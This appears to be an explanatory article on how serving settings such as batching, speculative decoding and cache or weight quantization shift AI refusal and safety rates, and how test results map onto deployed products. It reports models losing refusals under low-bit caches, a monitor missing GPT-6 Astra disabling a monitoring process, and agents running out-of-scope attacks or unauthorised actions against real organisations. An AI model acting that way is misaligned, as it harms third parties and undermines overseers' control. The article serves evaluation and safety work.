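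Output limits may also have affected one of the models in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen capped responses at 512 tokens and used each model's default template, which turns on reasoning for Qwen 3 8B. The model refused 92.5% of requests and fully complied with about 1%. Ri and colleagues, who allowed up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, found that the same model complied with 11.9% of AdvBench requests and 57.2% of HarmBench requests. Weighted in Larsen's proportions, those rates average about 32%. The studies used different judges and may have used different HarmBench items, but a gap this large suggests that many of the 512-token responses ended before the model reached an answer.

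Ri and colleagues wanted an answer from every run, so they ended any reasoning that reached their token limit and gave the model up to 1,024 more tokens to respond. At most 0.88% of the unmodified models' responses needed this, so it could have changed their totals only slightly. When comparing effort levels, the tester should raise the token limit with the effort level and log why each output ended. If many outputs still reach the limit, the tester should include the deployed limit as a separate condition, because users will get those unfinished decisions too.

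## Batching, speculative decoding and reduced numerical precision

Even at temperature 0, identical requests can get different answers on a busy server, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions:

- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ after rounding. The example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The sums inside a language model are usually less extreme, and adding the numbers in a different order normally changes only the last few digits of a score.

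### Why the order depends on other users

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. On this evidence, it rejects the common explanation that outputs vary in ordinary inference because a GPU does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish.

The lab blames changes in batch size instead. When the batch is large, each GPU core can do a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The order of addition therefore changes when fewer people are using the server. It can also depend on whether the server has already cached part of the prompt, which is common in agent sessions because the harness resends the history at every step.

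The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the text.

The remedy is a set of *batch-invariant kernels*, small GPU programs that each carry out one operation and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention over a long context is the hardest case. Ordinary software might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and into a different number of pieces the next. The lab's version fixes the piece size, so it always splits them into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232.

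With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were slower, though: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, another program for serving models. Batch-invariant kernels don't make results identical across different GPUs or software versions.

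### Batching and refusals

Eighty versions of a biography don't show that any decision changed. Kadadekar tested that directly with four studies, all at temperature 0.

The first study used three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Changing the batch changed 0.51% of labels on safety items and 0.14% on capability controls. Safety decisions may be more fragile, but scoring errors may explain part of the gap. Most of the apparent safety flips that a reviewer checked were scoring errors, as described earlier, and a reworded refusal is easier to mislabel than a multiple-choice answer.

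The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general skew, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%, depending on the model, and the type of safety training did not predict it. Of the 240 changes with a recorded direction, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The labels were assigned by automated text patterns and not checked by a human. If the share of scoring errors was as high as in the first study, the true rate for the most sensitive model would be about 0.65%.

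Models whose wording changed more often under batching also had more safety flips, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is inevitable, since a safety label can't change unless the text does. An operator can still use it by comparing texts automatically and saving the more resource-intensive safety tests for the models whose wording varies most.

In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether the content of neighbouring requests matters, using batches of eight. The study found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Server records confirmed a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases. If the other requests ran separately, the effect among the confirmed cases would have to be about 21 points to produce 4.7 points overall. Of the 31 flips, 28 went from safe to unsafe. This imbalance is in the opposite direction to the one in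 the 15-model study, so it deserves a larger test.

The fourth study provides the best evidence about the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 items whose labels had changed in the first study. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 22 labels changed again, 15 of them in the original direction. With batch-invariant kernels, no label or word of text changed. For these items and this server, the order in which the kernels add numbers seems to explain all the flips. The 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of the flip rate for ordinary requests, because the rerun included only items that had already flipped.

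Batch-invariant kernels make a decision repeatable, but not necessarily safe. If a model's scores for complying with a harmful request and refusing it are nearly equal, and the fixed order of floating-point operations happens to favor compliance, the model will comply every time.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes a few tokens at a time, say five. The main model computes scores for all five positions in one pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one at a time. At temperature 0, the main model keeps the proposals before the first one that differs from its own top choice, and replaces that one with its choice. The draft model can therefore change the speed, but it doesn't change the text except through rounding differences.

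Above temperature 0, strict speculative decoding accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the main model's probability for that token and q is the draft model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement so that the output overall still follows the main model's probabilities. A looser rule, typical acceptance, is faster but doesn't guarantee this.

The safety concern is that a badly behaved draft model might influence the main model's answer. Kadadekar tested this at temperature 0 with a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers, using human preference data with the labels reversed. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful test prompts, compared with 93% for the original draft model. When paired with an unmodified main model, the two draft models led to identical output in all 4,006 comparisons. This result is expected from the algorithm, so the test mainly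 shows that vLLM implements the check correctly.

When Kadadekar compared speculative decoding with the main model working alone, 267 of 2,859 outputs differed, probably because checking several tokens at once changes the order in which numbers are added. Only the 10 flips mentioned earlier changed a safety label. Among the matched comparisons of refusal rates, the largest difference (Cohen's h = 0.024) came from changing the number format.

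That change was from float16 to bfloat16. Both formats use 16 bits, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of numbers with fewer digits of precision. According to the abstract, the switch altered 36% to 53% of output bytes. The results section gives nearly the same figures for the share of outputs that stayed identical, which would mean that 47% to 64% changed. Either way, much of the text changed, while safety rates moved by at most 2.7 points. Kadadekar reports that every rate stayed within the 3-point equivalence range, although the samples look too small to establish this, as explained earlier. A manual check of 600 changed outputs found none that had switched between refusal and compliance, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such switches at about 0.5%.

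Kadadekar, an independent researcher, is the only author of both papers. Most of the models are small, the tests use single prompts rather than agent sessions, and nearly all the evidence comes from vLLM. One run used a 70-billion-parameter main model, but it can't show whether speculative decoding changed anything because there was no matching run without it. The results don't cover temperatures above 0, where the looser acceptance rule could give the draft model real influence.

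### Storing the cache in fewer bits

Quantizing the key-value cache can disturb a model's calculations much more than batching and speculative decoding, which affect only the last digits. For each token in the context, every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model generates a new token, it compares the current position with all the keys to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, then averages the values using those weights. In a long session the cache can take up most of the memory used, and storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the cache about four times smaller.

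Quantization divides the range of the stored numbers into equal steps:

step size = (largest value − smallest value) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Here b is the number of bits. Eight bits give 255 steps and 4 bits give only 15.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu and colleagues tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts from five test sets. They kept the weights at 16 bits and changed only the cache's precision. The table shows conditional flip rates for six of the models on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. The last column gives the ratio of *perplexity* at 4 bits to perplexity at 16 bits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a ratio of 1.00 would mean no loss.

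| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity ratio at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | about 6,900 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 1.10 |

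No bit width below 16 was safe for every model. Gemma kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B began to lose refusals at 6 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals, far more than the median of 3.7% across all 11 models. At 2 bits, every model lost at least half its refusals.

Mistral-7B is the main example of a loss that perplexity does not detect, but with the 4-bit cache its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. The published percentages imply that about 50 refusals became compliances and about 44 compliances became refusals, a difference that would not be significant in a McNemar test. The cache changed many individual decisions, probably those with small margins, without making Mistral clearly more compliant.

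Qwen-2.5-7B did become much more compliant, but its perplexity was a clear warning sign. At 6 bits, perplexity had already risen from 6.5 to 1,803, and the share of ordinary prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. The 4-bit results are hard to interpret. The model refused only 10.0% of the AdvBench requests but 97.2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its output may have been too garbled to help anyone do harm, but human annotators who were told to count garbled answers as refusals still found a flip rate of 90.5%. They read only 200 responses across four models, so a larger check of Qwen's answers would be worthwhile.

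Most of these tests simulated quantization by rounding the numbers and then restoring them to 16 bits. Xu and colleagues also served Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with two real 8-bit floating-point cache formats, using 100 AdvBench prompts. The e4m3 format, which keeps 3 bits for a number's digits, flipped 7 of 99 refusals (7.1%). The e5m2 format, which gives one of those bits to the range instead, flipped 30 (30.3%). The simulated 8-bit cache, with evenly spaced steps, flipped 0.2%. A log entry of "8-bit cache" therefore omits the number format, which can greatly change how many refusals flip. The test covers one sensitive model, so other models may lose far fewer refusals.

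The effect of the cache also depends on other settings. Raising the temperature to 0.6 changed the flip rates of four models by less than 5 points, and adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler did not consistently worsen the losses in the two models tested. Adding a system prompt about safety had a larger and less predictable effect. With a 2-bit cache, it lowered Mistral-7B's flip rate by 35 points but raised Qwen-2.5-7B's by 11.

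### Why perplexity can miss the loss

Perplexity is an average over many tokens:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token)

If rounding made one token in every 1,000 about 150 times less likely and left the others unchanged, perplexity would rise by only 0.5%, yet that one token could be the first word of a refusal. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, and Xu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which seldom call for a refusal.

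The paper offers a geometric explanation for why refusals are more vulnerable than other behaviour. A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in that space. If the signal along those directions is weak, rounding noise can swamp it while barely affecting the state as a whole. The paper calculates that refusal would be 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than average if the signal energy along those directions were lower by the same factor. The abstract presents this ratio as a finding, but the main text only argues that it would explain the results.

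The damage also depends on which numbers share a scale. Suppose one channel, meaning one position in the key, varies over a range of 60, while a channel that matters for refusal varies over a range of 2. If both share one 4-bit scale, each step is 60/15 = 4, twice the second channel's whole range, so nearly all of that channel's information is lost. If the second channel has its own scale, its steps are 2/15, or about 0.13. Separate scales help much less if refusal depends on the channel with the wide range, because that channel already had most of the available steps.

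Experiments that changed only part of the cache support this account. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's flip rate at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%, but cut Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at 4 bits only from 90.3% to 88.2%. In a smaller test on Qwen, quantizing only the first layer's cache to 3 bits flipped 68.8% of refusals. Keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits lowered Qwen's flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

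Xu and colleagues predict which remedy will work for a model from how much separate scales help at its most sensitive layer. They report that this picks the right direction for all nine of their main models. However, it recommended grouped scales for Llama-3.1-8B, and in one test at 3 bits those scales increased the flips by 46%. An operator should therefore still run refusal tests after applying the remedy.

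### Weight quantization

Operators usually quantize weights once and serve the same rounded file to everyone, so a tester can examine that file as if it were a new model. The effect of rounding the cache, however, varies with the text of each request, and batching noise also varies with traffic.

The broadest result on weights comes from *Q-resafe* (2025). Xu and colleagues report that it found consistent safety losses across 66 quantized model versions. The smaller studies discussed earlier found that 4-bit weights mostly flip decisions that had thin margins. Kadadekar writes that quantization had much larger effects than batching in companion studies on the same server, and recommends testing quantization first.

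Researchers still dispute whether quantization damages refusal in particular or simply adds noise. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares quantized chat models with matched disturbances to address this. If random noise of the same size flips as many refusals as quantization does, thin margins are enough to explain the flips. If quantization flips more, the pattern of the rounding errors must matter too. Either way, operators can't rely on general quality scores to detect the lost refusals, as *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) says in its title.

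### The same model on different hosts

Companies that serve the same open model may use different GPUs, kernels, number formats and cache formats, any of which can alter the scores. None of the studies above compares refusals across commercial hosts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The closest measurement is in a footnote to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which reports a rerun of Qwen-2.5-7B with its original 16-bit cache in a different software container. The model followed every formatting instruction on 63.96% of prompts, instead of 69.50%. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the two environments handle numbers. The gap is more than half as large as the 9.6-point drop from cutting the cache to 8 bits. Elsewhere, the paper describes its results as deterministic across hardware, but this rerun shows that an unchanged configuration can score differently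 in a different container. A tester who runs the baseline on one host and the new setting on another could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the setting.

To compare hosts, a tester would send the same items to each one several times and subtract the repeat flip rates, as for any other setting. A difference would show that the hosts aren't interchangeable for that model, but the tester would need control of the servers to find the cause.

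### Ranking the settings

The table lists the measured effects from largest to smallest. The cache figures are shares of baseline refusals that became compliant responses, while the batching and speculative-decoding figures are shares of all safety labels or comparisons.

| Setting changed | Measured effect on safety decisions | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cache at 2 bits | 50% to 98% of refusals lost | 11 |
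| Cache at 4 bits | 0% to 90%, median 3.7% | 11 |
| Cache in 8-bit floating point | 7.1% or 30.3%, depending on the format | 1 |
| Cache at 8 bits, evenly spaced steps | 0% to 3.2%, median 0.2% | 11 |
| Batch size | 0.00% to 2.39% of labels changed | 15 |
| Speculative decoding at temperature 0 | 0.35% of comparisons changed label | 3 pairs |

Three settings are hard to place in this order. Switching between 16-bit formats changed safety rates by up to 2.7 points, but more decisions may have flipped than this suggests, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in a rate. Neighbouring requests had no detectable overall effect, though the test could have missed a fairly large one. Weight quantization probably belongs above batching, but the studies here don't measure its effect on refusals in comparable units.

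The top of the ranking is reliable. A 2-bit cache severely damaged every model, and no plausible scoring error could explain the difference between its effect and that of batching. The lower rows are too close to rank, since they come from different models, prompts and scoring methods. The order also varies by model. A 4-bit cache flipped only 0.2% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals, less than batching changed in the most sensitive of the 15 models. An operator can use the ranking to decide what to test first, but needs to measure the model in question before skipping any of these tests.

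The impact of a setting depends on how many people it affects as well as the size of the effect. A 2-bit cache affects only users whose operator chose it, whereas batch size varies on almost every shared server. At the audited rate of 0.16%, batching would change about 1,600 decisions in a million requests like those in the test set. The number should be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

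## What unmeasured settings do to claims about deployed safety

Suppose a company tests its office assistant and finds that it deletes files without the required confirmation on 1% of tasks. The company then says that its product does this 1% of the time. Written out, the argument is:

1. Under configuration A, the assistant broke the rule on 1% of test tasks.
2. The product runs under a mix of configurations.
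3. Therefore, the product breaks the rule on 1% of tasks.

The conclusion follows only if the rate doesn't depend on the settings that differ between A and the mix, or if the test covered the mix. Context length, compaction, reasoning effort and cache precision have all changed safety decisions in at least some models, so the company can't assume the first condition holds.

The test tasks must also resemble what users ask for, and developers often pick hard cases on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that error rates on its main safety benchmarks don't represent average production traffic. OpenAI built those benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Such rates are useful for comparing two models or two configurations, but they aren't deployed rates under any settings. The calculations below assume representative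 tasks, so that only the configuration is in doubt.

### How far the deployed rate can differ

Suppose 80% of the product's traffic matches configuration A and nobody has tested the other 20%. The deployed rate is

R = w × r + (1 − w) × u

where w is the share of traffic that matches the test, r is the rate measured there, and u is the unknown rate in the rest. If u is 0%, the deployed rate is 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%. If u is 100%, it is 0.8% + 20% = 20.8%. Running more tasks under configuration A makes r more precise but leaves the 20-point gap, which is simply the untested share. If the company tests the rest and finds a rate of 5%, the deployed rate is 0.8% + 1% = 1.8%, nearly double the figure it announced.

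A rate of 100% is extreme, but the company would need evidence to assume a lower limit. If the untested rate were at most ten times the tested one, the deployed rate would be no more than 2.8%. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, however, a long history raised GPT-5.5's violations from 1.0% to 12.4%, and an increase that large in the untested fifth would bring the deployed rate to 3.3%.

The formula also shows how much coverage a claim needs. If a company measured a rate of 1% and wants to claim that the deployed rate is below 2% without assuming anything about u, it could leave only about 1% of its traffic untested.

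Sampling error also makes the deployed rate uncertain. If the 1% rate was measured on 1,000 tasks and the 5% rate on 200, the 95% confidence interval for the deployed rate of 1.8% runs from about 1.0% to 2.6%. The smaller test contributes 60% of the variance, although its configuration handles only a fifth of the traffic. Assigning about 425 of the 1,200 tasks to that configuration would give the most precise estimate.

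### From a sweep to a deployment estimate

With more than two configurations, the calculation is the same. The tester multiplies each cell's rate by its share of traffic and adds up the results. These figures are invented:

| Configuration | Share of tasks | Violation rate | Contribution to the deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short session, default effort | 70% | 1% | 0.70 points |
| Short session, low effort | 15% | 2% | 0.30 points |
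| Long session, default effort | 12% | 6% | 0.72 points |
| Long session, low effort | 3% | 15% | 0.45 points |
| All | 100% | | 2.17% |

Long sessions make up 15% of the tasks but account for 54% of the violations, so the company would gain most by improving those.

To calculate the deployed rate, the company needs the share of tasks run under each combination of settings, not just under each setting. Suppose it knew only that 15% of tasks came from long sessions and 18% used low effort. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 15% of tasks, so the deployed rate could be between 1.9% and 3.1%.

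The shares must also use the same unit as the rate, so a violation rate per action needs shares of actions as its weights. If long sessions are 15% of sessions but each contains ten times as many actions as a short one, they account for 64% of actions.

Finally, the deployed rate is an average over users, so it can be a poor estimate for an individual user. Someone who always works in long sessions at low effort sees a violation rate of 15%, compared with 2.17% overall.

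### When the agent and the classifier weaken together

Companies often test an agent and its safety classifier separately and then multiply the two failure rates. This works only if the failures are independent, and they won't be if both get worse on the same long inputs. Here is another invented example:

| | Share of tasks | Agent proposes a harmful action | Classifier misses it | Harmful action goes through |
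|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short inputs | 80% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Long inputs | 20% | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Average | | 2.8% | 20% | 1.28% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.8% × 20% = 0.56%, less than half the true rate. The missing 0.72 percentage points are the covariance between the two failure rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together. If both teams had tested only short inputs, they would have predicted 0.1%, too low by a factor of 13.

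Earlier results make this pattern plausible. GPT-5.5 broke more rules in long histories, and the classifiers in *LongGuard* missed more unsafe passages in long inputs. The two results come from different tasks, so they can't show how large the combined effect would be in one product.

Multiplying the agent's and classifier's rates can give a wrong result even when done separately for short and long inputs, because the agent may fail on the same tasks that are hardest for the classifier. For example, both models may miss the fact that makes an action dangerous if it is deep in a long log. So the tester should run the agent and classifier together on the same tasks and count the harmful actions that go through.

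### Objections to configuration testing

Some settings have tiny effects, as Kadadekar's batching studies showed. An equivalence test can justify dropping such a setting from later sweeps if the test's margin is small compared with the measured rate. But ten settings that each pass with a margin of half a point could together add 5 points. The result also applies only to the model and range of settings tested, because a setting that has no effect in a short context may matter in a long one.

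A company can't test every combination, and it doesn't need to. It can use the two-stage screening described earlier and favour the combinations that are common in its traffic. It can also restrict the product to the tested range, for example by disabling low effort in long sessions. In the invented table, that would lower the deployed rate from 2.17% to 1.90%. But a restriction can also create an untested configuration, for example if the company caps the context at the longest length it tested and the harness responds by summarising the history.

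Another way to cover the mix is to sample it. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one in the production harness. The tasks already had histories from the staff's work, so nobody had to list the combinations. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

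The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to put down to chance, but the rates are harder to apply elsewhere. OpenAI says the results are most useful for judging internal risk because outside users' traffic differs. A language model also simulated the tools' responses. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by having a monitor read the models' reasoning, but it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour the monitor missed.

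A third objection is that testers can cover every configuration by testing only the strongest one. They give the agent the best tools, a large budget and no safeguards, on the theory that any weaker configuration must be less dangerous.

This is reasonable for capability, because an agent that can't break into a network under the most favourable settings probably can't do so under more restrictive ones. But it's hard to know whether the settings really are the most favourable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour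 limit would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI treats the results as a minimum and expects that better software around the model or a larger budget could improve them.

Refusals and classifiers have no such ordering, because the most capable configuration need not be the least safe. GPT-oss-120b withheld fewer harmful answers at low reasoning effort, and a 2-bit cache removed many refusals. OpenAI found a similar problem with monitors when it instructed GPT-6 Astra to disable a test monitoring process while doing ordinary coding work. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning missed this more often at low effort, when the model was less likely to mention the hidden task. Testing only at maximum effort would have made this monitor look more reliable than it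 is.

### When the tested system is not the released one

AISI's tests also show how much a tested system can differ from the product. In September 2026, it reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model had to solve difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so nothing reached a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

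This is good evidence that the model, without its classifiers, doesn't reliably stay within its assigned scope in this kind of simulation. It also supports the comparison between models. It can't provide a rate for the released product, because it includes no runs with the classifiers on. The rate would fall to 1.5% if the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks and to 14.6% if they stopped half, and the test doesn't show which figure is closer. AISI also warns that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

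The rate depended heavily on the instructions. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's findings, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 samples (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12.0% differs from the 29.2%, probably because the two count different runs or outcomes. The instructions are part of the request, not the configuration, but the thirtyfold difference shows that a rate measured under one condition can be a poor guide to the rate under another.

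The replies to the agent mattered too. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, but an automated message told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In a product, a person might have answered instead and refused.

Agents have also taken unauthorised actions outside simulations. In a July 2026 test, AISI gave agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says that this combination of conditions doesn't reflect how the public accesses these models, so the test doesn't show how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

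Developers can respond to such tests by pointing out that the tested configuration differs from the deployed one. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair reason not to apply AISI's result directly to the product, but evidence that the product is safe would have to come from running the same test on the released version with its safeguards on.

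### Configuration faults in production

Even if a company tests the whole mix of settings correctly, its result can go out of date, because the mix can change without a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's software began misrouting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a one-million-token context window. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers. During the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests.

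Suppose a company measured a 1% violation rate on the correct servers and measured nothing on the others. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the deployed violation rate would be between 0.99% and 1.79%. If 16% were misrouted, it would be between 0.84% and 16.84%. The change in routing alone would make the range 20 times wider.

The fault also affected users unevenly, so the same model name covered different mixes of correctly routed and misrouted requests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

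Another fault was in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could even drop the most probable token. If that token began a refusal, a wide decision margin would not prevent it from being dropped.

These faults show that ordinary checks can miss a configuration fault. They are not evidence that refusals changed, because Anthropic describes them as reducing the quality of responses and gives no safety rates. Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried each change on a small group. It says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

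Test systems can also be misconfigured. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. According to Help Net Security, this gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI published Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, on September 3 and revised them on September 22 because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

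### What evaluators disclose

Existing guidance covers only part of the step from testing to deployment. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and asked for comments on when they are more or less useful than other methods.

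The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) has also published a best-practice document on automated evaluations. The document does not cover automated refusal tests, evaluations of agents or the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but the network says that agents raise further issues, including the design of the software around the model and how the test environment is configured. The document gives testers no guidance on whether a refusal rate applies to a product.

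Developers do disclose some important settings. OpenAI gives these for several of the Astra evaluations:

| Evaluation | What OpenAI says about the configuration |
|---|---|
| Main safety benchmarks | No system-level safeguards |
| Jailbreaks | None of the safeguards used in production |
| Obeying restrictions | No system-level safeguards; main results at maximum reasoning effort |
| Deceiving users | Without the standard instructions that OpenAI's own products include to prevent deception |
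| Realistic office work | Both with and without the default confirmation policy |
| Simulated internal coding | Production harness and its system prompt |

OpenAI says it leaves safeguards out to test the model's underlying behaviour. That is sensible, but it means most of these results describe one layer of the product. Combining them into one overall safety level would also be misleading, because they come from different configurations. The description of the main safety benchmarks gives no temperature, context length or output limit, so an outside tester couldn't reproduce the conditions from it.

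The office-work evaluation is the most useful for judging the product because it includes the configuration users get by default. In that configuration, the agent receives a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The table shows how often the agent's work led to an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
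|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy (default) | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy reduced Sol's rate by 57% but Astra's by 12%, so a company couldn't have predicted the benefit for Astra from the benefit for Sol. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Only the second ratio describes what users would gain by switching from Sol to Astra under the default settings. OpenAI designed the tasks to be adversarial, so even the rates measured with the policy don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

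### What to record and when to test again

A minimum record should let someone else rebuild the tested configuration and compare it with the deployed one.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the precision of its weights |
| Context | Window, fill at each decision, system prompt, and method of truncation or summarising |
| Generation | Temperature, other sampling settings, seed, reasoning effort and output limit |
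| Server | Provider, hardware, software version, cache format, batch sizes and speculative decoding |
| Harness | Version, tools, step limit, and who or what answers the agent's questions |
| Safeguards | Classifier version, the text it receives, threshold, and what happens when it gives no verdict |
| Test | Dates, items, repeats, scoring method, and which settings the tester could confirm |
| Deployment | Share of traffic in each configuration, and the date of the count |

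For hosted models, the tester may have to write "unknown" in several server fields. This is still useful, because the reader can then see which settings could change without anyone noticing.

A change to anything in the first six rows should trigger a new test, including a supplier's change to a default. A longer context window should also trigger one, even if every old request would still fit, because sessions can then grow beyond the tested length. Traffic can also shift, so the company can set a limit on the untested share and raise an alarm when that share exceeds it. Under the earlier claim of a deployed rate below 2%, the limit would be about 1%, and misrouting on the scale of August 31 would have exceeded it within the hour. If a hosted service can change without notice, the company also needs to repeat the test on a schedule.

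Most changes don't need a full sweep. The company can start by running the same few hundred or few thousand items under the old and new configurations. These should include long inputs and requests near the boundary between refusing and complying. If an equivalence test passes with a margin that suits the claim, the old result can stand. If the test fails or is inconclusive, the company should fully test the new configuration before using it in the product.

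The published claim should then state the range it covers. For the office assistant, it might read:

> In September 2026, version 3.2 of the assistant deleted files without the required confirmation in 10 of 1,000 representative tasks (1.0%; 95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%). It ran with up to 32,000 tokens of context, default reasoning effort and the safety classifier on. These settings covered 80% of tasks in August, and we have not measured the rate for the other 20%.
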